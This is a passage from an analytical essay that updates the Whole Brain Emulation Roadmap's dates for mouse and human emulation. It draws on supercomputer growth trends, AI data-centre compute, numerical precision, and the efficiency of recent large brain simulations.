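The mouse date depends more on the individual jumps in the top supercomputer's speed than on the average growth rate. Since Tianhe-2, the average step has been a doubling every 26 months. Two more such steps would take the leader from LineShine's speed to 8.8 exaflops, just short of the requirement, and a third would come in late 2032. A fair range for the mouse date is 2030 to 2033.

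The same method gives dates for the other animals in the Roadmap. The new dates use 6 to 7.5 years per factor of ten.

| Brain | Share of human synapses | Level 5 date in the Roadmap | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.1% | 2022 | 2030–2031 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 2024 | 2032–2034 |
| Cat | 3% | 2028 | 2039–2042 |
| Macaque | 14% | 2030 | 2043–2047 |
| Human | 100% | 2033 | 2048–2053 |

The earlier dates put mouse emulation 11 years before human emulation. If computing power takes 7.2 years to grow tenfold, the gap is more than 21 years. Sandberg and Bostrom had pointed out that slower computer growth would widen this gap. The wider gap would give people more warning, with two decades to study working animal emulations before a human one was affordable, provided that computing power is the limiting factor for human emulation.

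*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, provides a partly independent comparison. It extrapolates trends in supercomputers, brain wiring maps and large-scale recording of brain activity, and projects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain in about 2034, a marmoset brain in about 2044 and a human brain later than that. The mouse date is close to the one above, but the agreement doesn't strongly support either date, because the RIKEN date also depends on progress in measuring the brain, and a cell-level simulation may be less detailed than level 5.

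### Comparison with the Roadmap's cautious column

The delays above all count from the earlier of the Roadmap's two dates for each level. For level 5, the Roadmap gives 2033 based on supercomputers and 2068 based on off-the-shelf computers, whose FLOPS per dollar it projects to grow tenfold every 6.4 years. The revised range of 2048 to 2053 lies between these dates. Since 2013, the performance of the top supercomputers has also grown tenfold roughly every 6.4 years.

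Sandberg and Bostrom can reasonably be defended against the charge that they simply extended a fast trend that didn't last, because they also published a slower rate that has described supercomputers fairly well. Their general conclusion has also held up better than the 2033 date. They wrote that if electrophysiological models are enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The new level 5 range straddles 2050, and the mouse comes about two decades before it.

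The defence is limited because the 2068 date assumes a budget of $1 million, while the 2033 date assumes a $100 million machine. With $100 million, off-the-shelf computers reach level 5 in 2055. The Roadmap's range for that budget is therefore 2033 to 2055, and the new estimate of 2052 is near the late end. For level 6, the Roadmap's cautious date with $100 million is 2074, the same as the new estimate.

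If the fastest machines now cost more than Roadrunner did, the comparison gets worse. With $500 million, the cautious column reaches level 5 in 2051, a year before the estimate of 2052, so supercomputers would have grown slightly more slowly than in the pessimistic case.

The match in growth rates also doesn't confirm the commodity forecast. The 6.4-year figure describes growth in computing power per dollar, while the 7.2-year figure describes growth in the fastest machine's power, regardless of price. Testing the commodity forecast would require price data for ordinary processors since 2008, which the TOP500 does not collect. A date can also easily fall within a range that spans 35 years.

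### Budgets and record machines

The easiest way to get a wrong date is to combine a small budget with the speed of a large machine. A project gets LineShine's full 2.198 exaflops only if it can pay for the whole machine. If a machine like it costs $500 million, a project with $1 million can buy one five-hundredth of its speed, which is 2.7 factors of ten less. At 7.2 years per factor of ten, that project's level 5 date is 2072 instead of 2052. If the machine costs only $100 million, the date is 2067. A hundredfold difference in budget shifted the date by 7.4 years under the old growth rate and now shifts it by 14.4, so the mislabelled column in the Roadmap causes an error about twice as large as it did in 2008.

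The Roadmap subtracts 11.1 years from its supercomputer dates for a project that spends $1 billion. But at $500 million each, $1 billion buys two LineShines, and doubling the computing power makes the dates only 2.2 years earlier.

Rising prices also distort the growth rate. From Roadrunner to LineShine, speed grew tenfold every 5.4 years. If the price of the top machine rose from $100 million to $500 million over the same period, speed per dollar grew tenfold only every 6.8 years. A project with a fixed budget should use this slower rate.

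Another error is to draw a trend from a single record machine. Tianhe-2 was almost twice as fast as Titan, which had taken the lead only seven months earlier. Extending that jump would have given a tenfold gain every two years and a level 5 machine in 2024, while extending the flat record during Tianhe-2's long lead would have given no level 5 machine at all.

Less extreme choices of which machines to compare still change the date. Growth from Tianhe-2 to Frontier took 6.0 years per factor of ten, which gives a level 5 date of 2048. Growth from Tianhe-2 to Summit took 9.0 years per factor of ten, which gives 2059. The starting speed matters far less than the growth rate. At 7.2 years per factor of ten, the level 5 date would be only about seven months later if El Capitan still led instead of LineShine.

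### How long the growth rate can be trusted

In June 2013, a forecaster applying the same formula to Tianhe-2, with twenty years of steady data behind the 3.7-year rate, would have got 2033, the same year as in the Roadmap. Thirteen years later the answer is 2052. The date has receded by about a year and a half for every year that has passed.

The new estimate for level 5 is less well supported than the 2013 estimate was, because it extrapolates thirteen years of data for twenty-six years. The level 6 estimate extrapolates the same data for forty-eight years. The 7.2-year rate also depends on the choice of 2013 as a breakpoint. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, warned that fitting separate curves between chosen breakpoints can produce nearly any rate of progress, especially when a breakpoint is near the end of the data. The 2013 break is safer than most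 because it appears in the combined performance of all 500 machines as well as at the top of the list, but another could occur in 2030.

Sandberg had by then replaced the Roadmap's single dates with a probability distribution. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. Each one drew at random

- a level of detail centred on electrophysiology, usually within a level or so of it
- a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely
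- a curve for computing power per dollar, fitted to a random resampling of historical data and bending towards a ceiling at some point

In each simulated future, emulation arrived once the budget could buy enough computing power and both scanning and neuroscience were ready, with the dates for those two drawn at random. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient.

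He then replaced the bending curve with a plain exponential, and the median moved 51 years, from 2064 to 2115. The exponential gave a later date even though it never levels off, because it followed the long-run average of computer progress, while the bending curve also reflected the faster growth after 2000. Using a different historical dataset with the bending curve moved the median by only five years.

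Sandberg says to take these results "with a great deal of salt", because they largely reflect his own guesses about the inputs. They also include delays from scanning and neuroscience, so they aren't directly comparable with the computing dates above. But they show how much a forecast reaching past 2050 depends on the assumed growth curve.

Physical limits on energy efficiency become a constraint on the same timescale. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which falls only if the computer gets colder. Many of Sandberg's projections of energy efficiency approach or pass this limit after 2050. Efficiency would then keep improving at its usual pace only if computers used reversible logic, which avoids erasing information. The level 6 dates of 2066 to 2076 all fall in that period and are much less reliable than the level 5 dates. Projections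 based on AI data centres, which may already have more computing power than the listed machines, need a different starting point and a different growth rate.

The next large machine will provide some evidence about the growth rate. TOP500, quoted by ITPro, expects the next change at the top to depend on when "the next generation of large systems" is ready. One of these is Discovery, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects to receive in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). If a new machine takes the lead in November 2028, a score of about 4.7 exaflops would match tenfold growth every 7.2 years. A score of about 6.1 exaflops would match tenfold growth every 5.4 years, and 9.8 exaflops would match the old rate of every 3.7 years.

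Even the highest of those scores would not restore the Roadmap's dates. If the top system reached 9.8 exaflops in 2028, top-system performance would still have grown tenfold every 6.3 years on average since Tianhe-2. At that rate, the top system would reach the level 5 requirement in 2047.

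## Deciding whether AI data centres and unlisted machines count

All the revised dates assume that the top computer on the TOP500 is the fastest in the world, which was a fair assumption in 2008. Today the largest collections of processors belong to AI companies that don't submit them, and China has kept several very large machines off the list. If the fastest machines are missing from the list, some of the recent slowdown comes from which machines the TOP500 counts, and the emulation dates should be closer to the Roadmap's.

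### Machines that nobody submits

The TOP500's organisers partly agree. ITPro quotes their comment on the November 2026 list that "growth has indeed shifted toward AI factories, and from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system can put all its processors to work on one large problem, while a capacity system runs many smaller jobs side by side. The organisers blamed the shortage of new entries on scarce parts, not on slower technical progress. AI companies are buying up memory and other components. Five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

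Entry to the list is voluntary, and companies rarely submit their machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) write in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that a Linpack run ties up a machine and engineers that could be training AI models, and that competitors could learn something about a company's plans from a published score. Some scientific centres stay away too, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to The Next Platform.

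Microsoft's Eagle, one of the few large company machines on the list, gives an idea of how much computing power the list leaves out. It ranks seventh, at about 0.56 exaflops. In low-precision arithmetic it matches roughly 14,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. The largest AI data centre has a hundred times as many H100 equivalents.

But the AI machines missing from the TOP500 are too recent to explain most of the slowdown. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the largest AI supercomputer was Summit in June 2019 and 2020 and Frontier in June 2022 and 2023, both of which led the TOP500. The first company machine to lead their yearly table is a Meta cluster in June 2024. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and very little of Google's, so a company may have had the largest machine earlier. Still, both breaks in the TOP500's growth,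 in 2008 and 2013, came more than ten years before that Meta cluster. The missing machines therefore mainly affect the growth estimates for the last three years and the years to come.

### The Chinese exascale machines

insideHPC reported in November 2025 that China had several exascale-class systems but no longer took part in the TOP500. The best documented is Sunway OceanLight, which Pilz and colleagues list as the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2021. It has about 108,000 processors and a theoretical speed of 5.95 × 10^18 FLOPS in FP16. They give no Linpack score for it.

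OceanLight's processors serve mainly as general-purpose ones, so its 64-bit (FP64) peak can be roughly estimated. If they do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, that peak is about 1.5 exaflops. El Capitan and LineShine reach 64–80% of their peaks on Linpack, and at those rates OceanLight would score between 0.95 and 1.2 exaflops. It was probably just barely an exascale machine, but outsiders can't be sure without a Linpack run.

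Counting it would move the first exaflops machine from June 2022 to June 2021, and the Roadmap's level 4 date would have been two years too early instead of three. The Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) calls the five listed machines the only publicly verified exascale computers, so 2022 remains the verified date.

Pilz and colleagues think that Chinese owners stopped submitting to TOP500 to avoid American scrutiny. Earlier announcements had often led to sanctions, and the US had put several of China's national supercomputing centres on a trade blacklist. Submissions resumed with LineShine in June 2026, but TOP500 noted that no other big Chinese system appeared that November.

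OceanLight doesn't affect the level 5 date, because LineShine has since overtaken it. An unlisted machine would change that date only if it were faster than LineShine is now. If China had one twice as fast, growth since Tianhe-2 would have taken 6.2 years per factor of ten instead of 7.2, and the level 5 date would move from 2052 to 2047.

### How fast AI supercomputers grow

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus, with at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Performance in FP16 grew 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. The number of chips and the speed per chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

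The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. The slower rate means a tenfold gain every 3.6 years, close to the Roadmap's 3.7, although the two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, finds that the record for the largest site has grown even faster, by 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, or tenfold in under two years. This estimate is based on only ten record holders, and when Epoch AI varied its estimates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than the current leader, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, until the second half of 2027.

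In mid-November 2026, according to ITPro, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 2.12 million H100-equivalents between them. By the end of the month, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million and Abilene at 1.019 million, for a total of 2.49 million.

### What a million H100-equivalents can do

The 200,000 chips of the original Colossus have a combined peak of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOPS in FP16, so one H100 does about 9.9 × 10^14. A site with a million H100-equivalents therefore does

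10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 10^21 FP16 operations per second

The Roadmap's supercomputer line, extended to November 2026, stands at 97 exaflops, or 9.7 × 10^19. The site is about ten times above it, while LineShine is 44 times below. (Epoch AI counts equivalents by 8-bit speed. The H100 runs FP16 at half that speed, and the calculation assumes that newer chips do too.)

This comparison favours the AI site, because the Roadmap's line extends measured FP64 scores, while 10^21 is a theoretical peak in a much easier format. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22% of the original Colossus's speed, so El Capitan reaches 44 exaflops in FP16, or 24 times its Linpack score. Colossus 2's FP16 peak is about 800 times El Capitan's Linpack score, with a factor of 24 from the change of measure and a factor of 33 from the size of the site.

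At FP64 the same site would do far less. If its chips were a million H100s that worked as well as Eagle's do on Linpack, it would score about 38 exaflops, which is 17 times LineShine's score but well under half the Roadmap's line. The real figure is probably lower, and nobody can work it out from H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* explains that the H100 is only a unit and the actual chips will probably be Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin models. Since chip designers added special units for low-precision work, speed in those formats has risen much faster than FP64 speed. A chip that counts as several H100s at 8 bits may therefore match no more than one or two H100s at FP64.

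### The dates this series gives

Level 5 needs 10^22 FLOPS, ten times what a million H100-equivalents provide in FP16. If performance grows tenfold every 2.5 years, a site reaches 10^22 FLOPS in 2029. Starting from Colossus 2's current size moves that date only five months earlier. Pilz and colleagues' projection passes 10^22 FLOPS between June 2029 and June 2030.

The next table compares this series with the Roadmap and with the dates based on Linpack.

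| Emulation | Roadmap | TOP500, Linpack at FP64 | AI chips, FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, level 4 | 2019 | 2022 (Frontier) | 2018 (Summit) |
| Mouse, level 5 | 2022 | 2031 | 2022 (Frontier) |
| Human, level 5 | 2033 | 2052 | 2029 |
| Human, level 6 | 2044 | 2074 | 2036 |

The first two dates in the last column belong to machines on the TOP500. Summit had an FP16 peak of 3.5 exaflops when its Linpack score was 0.12 exaflops, and Frontier's FP16 peak was 14 exaflops. If FP16 peaks count, the Roadmap's first two dates were on time or slightly pessimistic, even without AI companies' machines. At 1.9-fold growth a year from El Capitan's 44 exaflops, public machines alone would reach level 5 in 2033, which would also meet the third date. LineShine has already fallen behind that pace, since it is slower than El Capitan on the lower-precision HPL-MxP test.

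### Growth that depends on spending

The leading AI supercomputers improved 2.5-fold a year partly because their owners increased spending on them 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year, or tenfold in 8.4 years. Power use doubled every year, while FP16 performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, or tenfold in 7.9 years. Both rates are slower than that of the top of the TOP500, which now improves tenfold in 7.2 years. AI companies still face the limits that slowed supercomputers, but have made up for them by spending more.

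Pilz and colleagues extend the trends to June 2030, when the leading system would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOPS in FP16, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. They think the chips and money could be found, but nine gigawatts at one site would be very hard to get. The largest site under construction listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

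An end to this spending growth would matter less for level 5 than for level 6, because Colossus 2 is only about seven times too slow for level 5. If budgets and power supplies stopped growing today, better chips alone would get a site of that size to level 5 in about 2033. Frozen budgets would move level 6 from 2036 to the late 2050s. The 2036 date was never plausible, though, because a level 6 machine built then would draw about 450 gigawatts even if efficiency kept improving at the recent rate.

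### Whether a brain emulation could use the machines

The choice between 2029 and 2052 depends on whether FP16 is precise enough for brain emulation and whether an emulation project could use an AI data centre.

The case for FP16 is fairly good. No instrument measures the strength of a synapse to sixteen decimal digits, so most of the digits FP64 stores have no biological meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues count FP16 operations in their hardware estimates. They also describe neuroscientists moving from specialised supercomputers to graphics chips, the same hardware AI companies use, including trial simulations near the scale of a human brain on large clusters.

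FP16 is less suited to Level 5 than to simpler models. Near a neuron's resting voltage of about −65 millivolts, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.06 millivolts apart. At the Roadmap's 10,000 updates a second, a voltage that drifts by one millivolt in ten milliseconds changes by 0.01 millivolts per update, and rounding would erase each change. Programmers can avoid this by keeping the running values in 32 bits and doing most of the arithmetic in 16, but that is slower. AI chips also reach their peak FP16 speed on large matrix multiplications, which make up little of a compartment model's work. So the true requirement lies between the FP16 and FP64 columns, probably nearer to FP16.

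A data centre may also contain several separate computers. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and warns that owners may split a site among many users. Adding the computing capacity of the Memphis and Abilene data centres gives a large total, but the two sites could not work together to run a single brain model in real time.

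Memory may be the limit rather than arithmetic, given the strain on it that Zanichelli and colleagues found. As a rough estimate, a level 5 model with 10^15 compartments, ten variables in each and two bytes per variable would have to move 2 × 10^20 bytes a second to read every variable once per update. Ten million H100s, enough for 10^22 FLOPS, can read about 3.4 × 10^19 bytes a second from their memory, a sixth of what the model needs. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, and this estimate leaves out the traffic between them.

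The Roadmap assumed an emulation project could get time on a TOP500 machine, but companies own about 80% of AI supercomputer capacity and use it to train and run their own models. Researchers can rent chips, but Pilz and colleagues find that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than academics can pay. On 4,000 H100s, a level 5 human model would run at best 2,500 times slower than real time, or 42 minutes for each second of brain activity.

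Buying the hardware is harder still. The original Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including the rest of the system. At that price, the ten million chips for a level 5 emulation would cost around $350 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. If hardware gets ten times cheaper every 8.4 years and FP16 precision is enough, a project with that budget would reach level 5 between 2044 (starting from El Capitan's performance per dollar) and 2048 (starting from Colossus's price per chip).

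AI hardware brings the date for a scientific project forward from 2052 by four to eight years. The 2029 date applies if an AI company devotes the world's largest computer, several times bigger than any that exists today, to emulating one brain.

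## Checking the forecasts against brain simulations that were run

According to the Roadmap's level 4 forecast, a machine that performs 10^18 FLOPS should run a spiking model of a whole human brain in real time. Frontier passed that speed in June 2022, but by November 2026 no team appeared to have published such a run. The fastest human-scale simulation with a published speed takes 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. The largest simulations use only 1% to 3% of their machines' theoretical peak speed.

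### Human-scale runs

In 2013 researchers ran NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, on 82,944 of the nodes, or separate computers, that make up the K computer in Japan. The model had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion connections, about 1% of the Roadmap's connection count for a human brain. One second of activity took 2,481 seconds (41 minutes) to compute, according to the survey of earlier work in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

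NEST divides a model's neurons among thousands of processes. In its older versions, every process received the spikes of all neurons and had to pick out the ones it needed. In 2018 Jordan and colleagues published a version for exascale machines that sends each process only the spikes it needs. It did not lead to much larger models. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, put the largest NEST benchmarks at about a billion neurons and ten trillion connections.

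Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used graphics chips to simulate a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion connections. It ran on 14,012 chips with a combined peak speed of 126 petaflops. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, 79 seconds at fifteen times a second and 119 seconds at thirty.

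The table compares these runs with other large ones. All the models except the mouse cortex use point neurons, which treat a whole cell as a single electrical unit. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Neurons | Connections | Machine | Real-time ratio | Share of peak FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,481 | – |
| Layered cortex, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 | – |
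| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | – | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 416 | – |
| Compass (IBM) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | – |
| Fudan whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65–119 | 3% at most |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics chips | 15 | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 | under 2% |
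| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – | 1.1% |

The 3% for the Fudan model comes from measurements by Lu and colleagues. Each chip can do about 9 teraflops, but the fastest of the five stages of the calculation they timed reached 0.15. Even added together, the five rates come to only 0.28 teraflops, about 3% of what the chip can do.

The Fudan team needed so many chips mainly for their memory. Lu and colleagues write that memory limits the number of neurons a chip can hold. Their machine had 224 terabytes of graphics memory for 126 petaflops, about 0.002 bytes per FLOPS. Dawn, which ran IBM's cat-scale model in 2009, had 144 terabytes for 0.5 petaflops, about 0.3 bytes per FLOPS. A team that buys enough modern chips to hold a brain model therefore gets far more computing power than the model can use.

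The Fudan result gives a rough date for level 4 that doesn't depend on the Roadmap's operation count. The Roadmap's brain has 10^15 connections, 21 times as many as the Fudan model. Running it in real time on the same kind of machine would take

126 petaflops × 65 × 21 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOPS of peak speed

This speed is 170 times the Roadmap's figure and 63 times LineShine's peak. If the speed of the fastest machine grows tenfold every 7.2 years, it would reach this level in about 2039, or in 2037 if the 126 petaflops is a 32-bit figure. With 10^14 connections, as in CerebroSim, the date would be about 2032. All three dates assume that the time per connection stays the same as the model grows.

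Wang and Aimone (2024) were more optimistic in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the published Fudan paper. They estimated that the Fudan model captured roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses using roughly a tenth of an exascale machine, which would put today's largest machines "in the ballpark" of what is needed to model every synapse. But the model has about a twentieth of the 10^15 synapses they estimate the brain has. Their comparison also leaves out speed. It supports the view that a full-sized spiking model could soon fit on one machine and run slowly.

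### Two announcements without a speed

In October 2026 the builders of Dawning 8000, a Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI chips, presented its ten leading applications. One is what WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026) calls the first digital twin of the human brain with 100 billion neurons. Jianfeng Feng, who leads the Fudan group, wants the twin to run as fast as a brain. Reports of the announcement don't give the twin's speed, so it isn't yet evidence for or against the level 4 date.

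JUPITER, a German exascale machine, is the other candidate. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a team under Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre is preparing to simulate billions of neurons on it and has demonstrated that a network the size of the human cortex would run there. The paper by Golosio and colleagues, including Diesmann, claims less. Their largest actual run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion connections on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, an Italian machine. For larger sizes, they had four processes each build their share of a network without the rest of it being built. This showed how much memory each chip would need and how long the network would take to set up, but not how fast it would run, because the processes exchanged no spikes.

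From these trials they project that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 connections. Running at real time still seems far off. Their macaque model has only 24 billion connections, yet it ran fifteen times slower than real time, even with a separate graphics chip for each of its 32 patches of cortex.

### Why spikes leave processors idle

Linpack runs efficiently on a supercomputer because its numbers sit in large, full tables. The processor fetches a block of them and does many multiplications on it before it needs the next block. A simulation of a spiking network does little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and when one fires, the program has to find the few thousand neurons it connects to and add a small number to each one's input.

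Two things make this slow:

- **Memory.** The connections of one neuron can lie next to each other in memory, but the neurons at their far ends are scattered. Each lookup therefore goes to a different place and brings back a number that the processor uses once or twice. Then it waits for the next.
- **Messages.** The target neurons are also spread over thousands of nodes, so one spike turns into many tiny messages.

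In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the messages in the simulation of the same name, the largest in the table, which they built at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The program runs as 294,912 processes. On average, each one sends its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. A network link comes close to its full speed only with packets of about four to eight kilobytes, and with 357-byte messages it would use about 4% of its capacity.

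Communication traffic is also uneven, since some brain regions fire more and have more connections than others. In *用上曙光8000之后，这些科学家的心更“野”了*, a Chinese news report by 赵 (2026), an engineer who optimises programs for Dawning 8000 says that communication makes up 90% or even 95% of some brain-like computing.

To run in real time, a simulation must also finish each step, including the exchange of spikes, within the time that step represents, no matter how many machines it uses. That limit is one millisecond for a model that advances in one-millisecond steps, and 0.1 milliseconds for several of the models in the table.

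### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim is the best test so far, because it ran on most of LineShine, the world's fastest machine, and Yutong Lu, who co-wrote it, is LineShine's chief designer. If it reached only a small share of the machine's peak speed, the reason was not unfamiliarity with the hardware.

Feng and colleagues dealt with the small messages by bundling spikes that travel in the same direction and passing the bundles from node to node along fixed routes. They also made use of the time a spike takes to arrive in a real brain, which averages 76 time steps in the model. Because of this delay, the program can send many spikes early, while the processors are still calculating, and hold them at the other end until they are due. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication routines.

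Second, they divided the receiving neurons among the processor's threads (streams of instructions that run side by side). Two spikes often reach the same neuron in the same step, and if two threads add them at once, one addition can overwrite the other. Programs usually prevent this with a lock that makes one thread wait. In CerebroSim only one thread ever updates a given neuron, so no thread has to wait for a lock. The third change is in how the program stores connections.

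On 18,432 nodes the program sustained 24.44 petaflops. Each node has a peak of 120.6 teraflops, so the share is

24.44 petaflops ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 teraflops) = 24.44 ÷ 2,223 = 1.1%

LineShine reaches 80% of its peak speed on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500, so CerebroSim runs at about 1.4% of the Linpack speed expected from the nodes it uses.

Most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused inside each node, where faster links between nodes would not help. On only 144 nodes, with a correspondingly small piece of brain, the program sustained 0.21 petaflops, or 1.2% of peak. A machine 128 times larger sustained almost as high a percentage.

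Feng and colleagues don't report how many seconds of brain activity CerebroSim's main calculation covered, so its real-time ratio can't be calculated from the paper. The calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. If it covered one second of activity, it ran about 2,900 times slower than real time, and if it covered a hundred, it ran about 29 times slower, which is faster than the Fudan model. The CerebroSim runs show that 10^14 connections fit on an exascale machine and that adding nodes speeds the program up almost in proportion (four times the nodes made the whole-brain model 3.8 times faster), but not that the model runs in real time.

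### Why CerebroSim is not an emulation

CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain, but it does not reproduce any particular person's brain. Its wiring is based on magnetic resonance imaging, which divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. The scans give each block's volume of grey matter and the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The program then picks the individual connections at random and draws their strengths and delays from bell curves.

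The program doesn't store the connections between neurons. Each time a neuron fires, the program calculates a starting number from details such as the neuron's identity, which a random number generator uses to recreate the neuron's connections. The same starting number always gives the same connections, so the program can discard them between spikes. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the ordinary amount.

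The method rules out learning, because a connection that the program recreates from a formula has the same strength every time, and any change from experience would have to be stored. Feng and colleagues left plasticity (the strengthening and weakening of synapses) out of the model on the grounds that biologists don't yet know enough to specify it for a whole brain.

Memories and skills are thought to depend on which connections a person has and how strong they are, but CerebroSim sets both at random. Sandberg and Bostrom raised this problem in 2008, when they called Izhikevich's similar method "rather ill suited for brain emulation."

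An emulation would have to store its connections, which would undo the saving. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes. If the 22% holds at full scale, keeping every connection in memory would take about 21,000 nodes, nearly all of LineShine's 22,680. The Roadmap's brain has ten times as many connections as CerebroSim's model.

The Fudan model comes a little closer to simulating a particular person's brain. Lu and colleagues adjusted it until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled real brain scans, and report a correlation above 0.65 in a visual task. But they set connection strengths for whole populations of neurons and drew the individual values at random. A human-scale run of either program would therefore test only the computing half of the level 4 forecast, not the half about copying a particular brain.

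### A detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku

The nearest test for level 5 is a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, published in November 2025 by Kuriyama and colleagues, who include researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, divided into 86 regions according to Dueweke in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Each neuron is modeled as a tree of compartments. The simulation takes about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, though this is a weak source because it is a personal blog.

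Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.31 petaflops for the run, on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. If both figures describe the same run, each second of activity took 32 seconds of computing at 7.31 petaflops, which is 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 9 million per connection. The Roadmap's level 5 figure, 10^22 FLOPS for 10^15 connections, works out to 10 million per connection.

The mouse model used about a quarter of the computation per neuron that the Roadmap allowed for, since its neurons have fewer connections. Some of the agreement must be luck, because Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied round numbers. Still, the first run of this kind gives no sign that they overestimated the computation needed for level 5 by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

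Arithmetic accounted for the smaller part of the computing demand. The simulation sustained one-sixtieth of the 442 petaflops that Fugaku scores on Linpack. Detailed neurons need more calculation per spike than point neurons, which should keep the processors busier, but the simulation reached a barely higher share of its machine's Linpack speed than CerebroSim did.

### What a low share of peak adds to the dates

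The revised dates assume that an emulation could run as efficiently as Linpack. If supercomputers take 7.2 years to become ten times faster, a program that reaches only a tenth of Linpack's speed is delayed by 7.2 years, and one that reaches a hundredth is delayed by 14.4 years. At the Roadmap's 3.7 years per tenfold increase, the delays would have been 3.7 and 7.4 years.

| Speed reached, as a share of Linpack | Years added | Human, level 4 | Mouse, level 5 | Human, level 5 | Human, level 6 |
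|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2022 | 2031 | 2052 | 2074 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 2031 | 2038 | 2060 | 2081 |
| 1.4% (CerebroSim) | 13.4 | 2037 | 2044 | 2066 | 2087 |
| 1% | 14.4 | 2038 | 2045 | 2067 | 2088 |

(For level 4, the years added count from a smooth trend through LineShine, which puts the first exaflops in early 2024 and not at Frontier's actual date.)

Extrapolating from the mouse cortex run would put human level 5 in about 2065. For level 4, the CerebroSim share gives 2037, close to the 2037–2039 that follows from the Fudan model's speed. These two level 4 estimates assume the same growth rate but are otherwise largely independent, since the first starts from the Roadmap's operation count and the second from a measured run time.

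The extra years apply only to forecasts that count just the model's own operations. IBM's exaflops figure already includes the waste, so adding the years would count it twice. The same is true of the dates calculated from the Fudan run.

The same inefficiency causes a shorter delay for AI data centres than for supercomputers, because AI data centres grow faster. A program that used 1% of peak FP16 performance would move their date for human level 5 from 2029 to 2034, if that growth could last that long.

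### Better software and special chips

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that algorithms would not improve, which was too cautious. Two runs on the K computer allow a clean comparison because the hardware was the same. The 2013 run took 2,481 seconds on 82,944 nodes to simulate one second of activity in a network with 11.1 trillion connections. The 2019 run took 322 seconds on 63,504 nodes for a network with 24.5 trillion. The later program needed 22 times less computing per connection, a gain equal to almost ten years of hardware growth at the present rate. Part of the gain came from an easier problem, since the 2019 model mostly connected nearby neurons, which kept more of its messages short.

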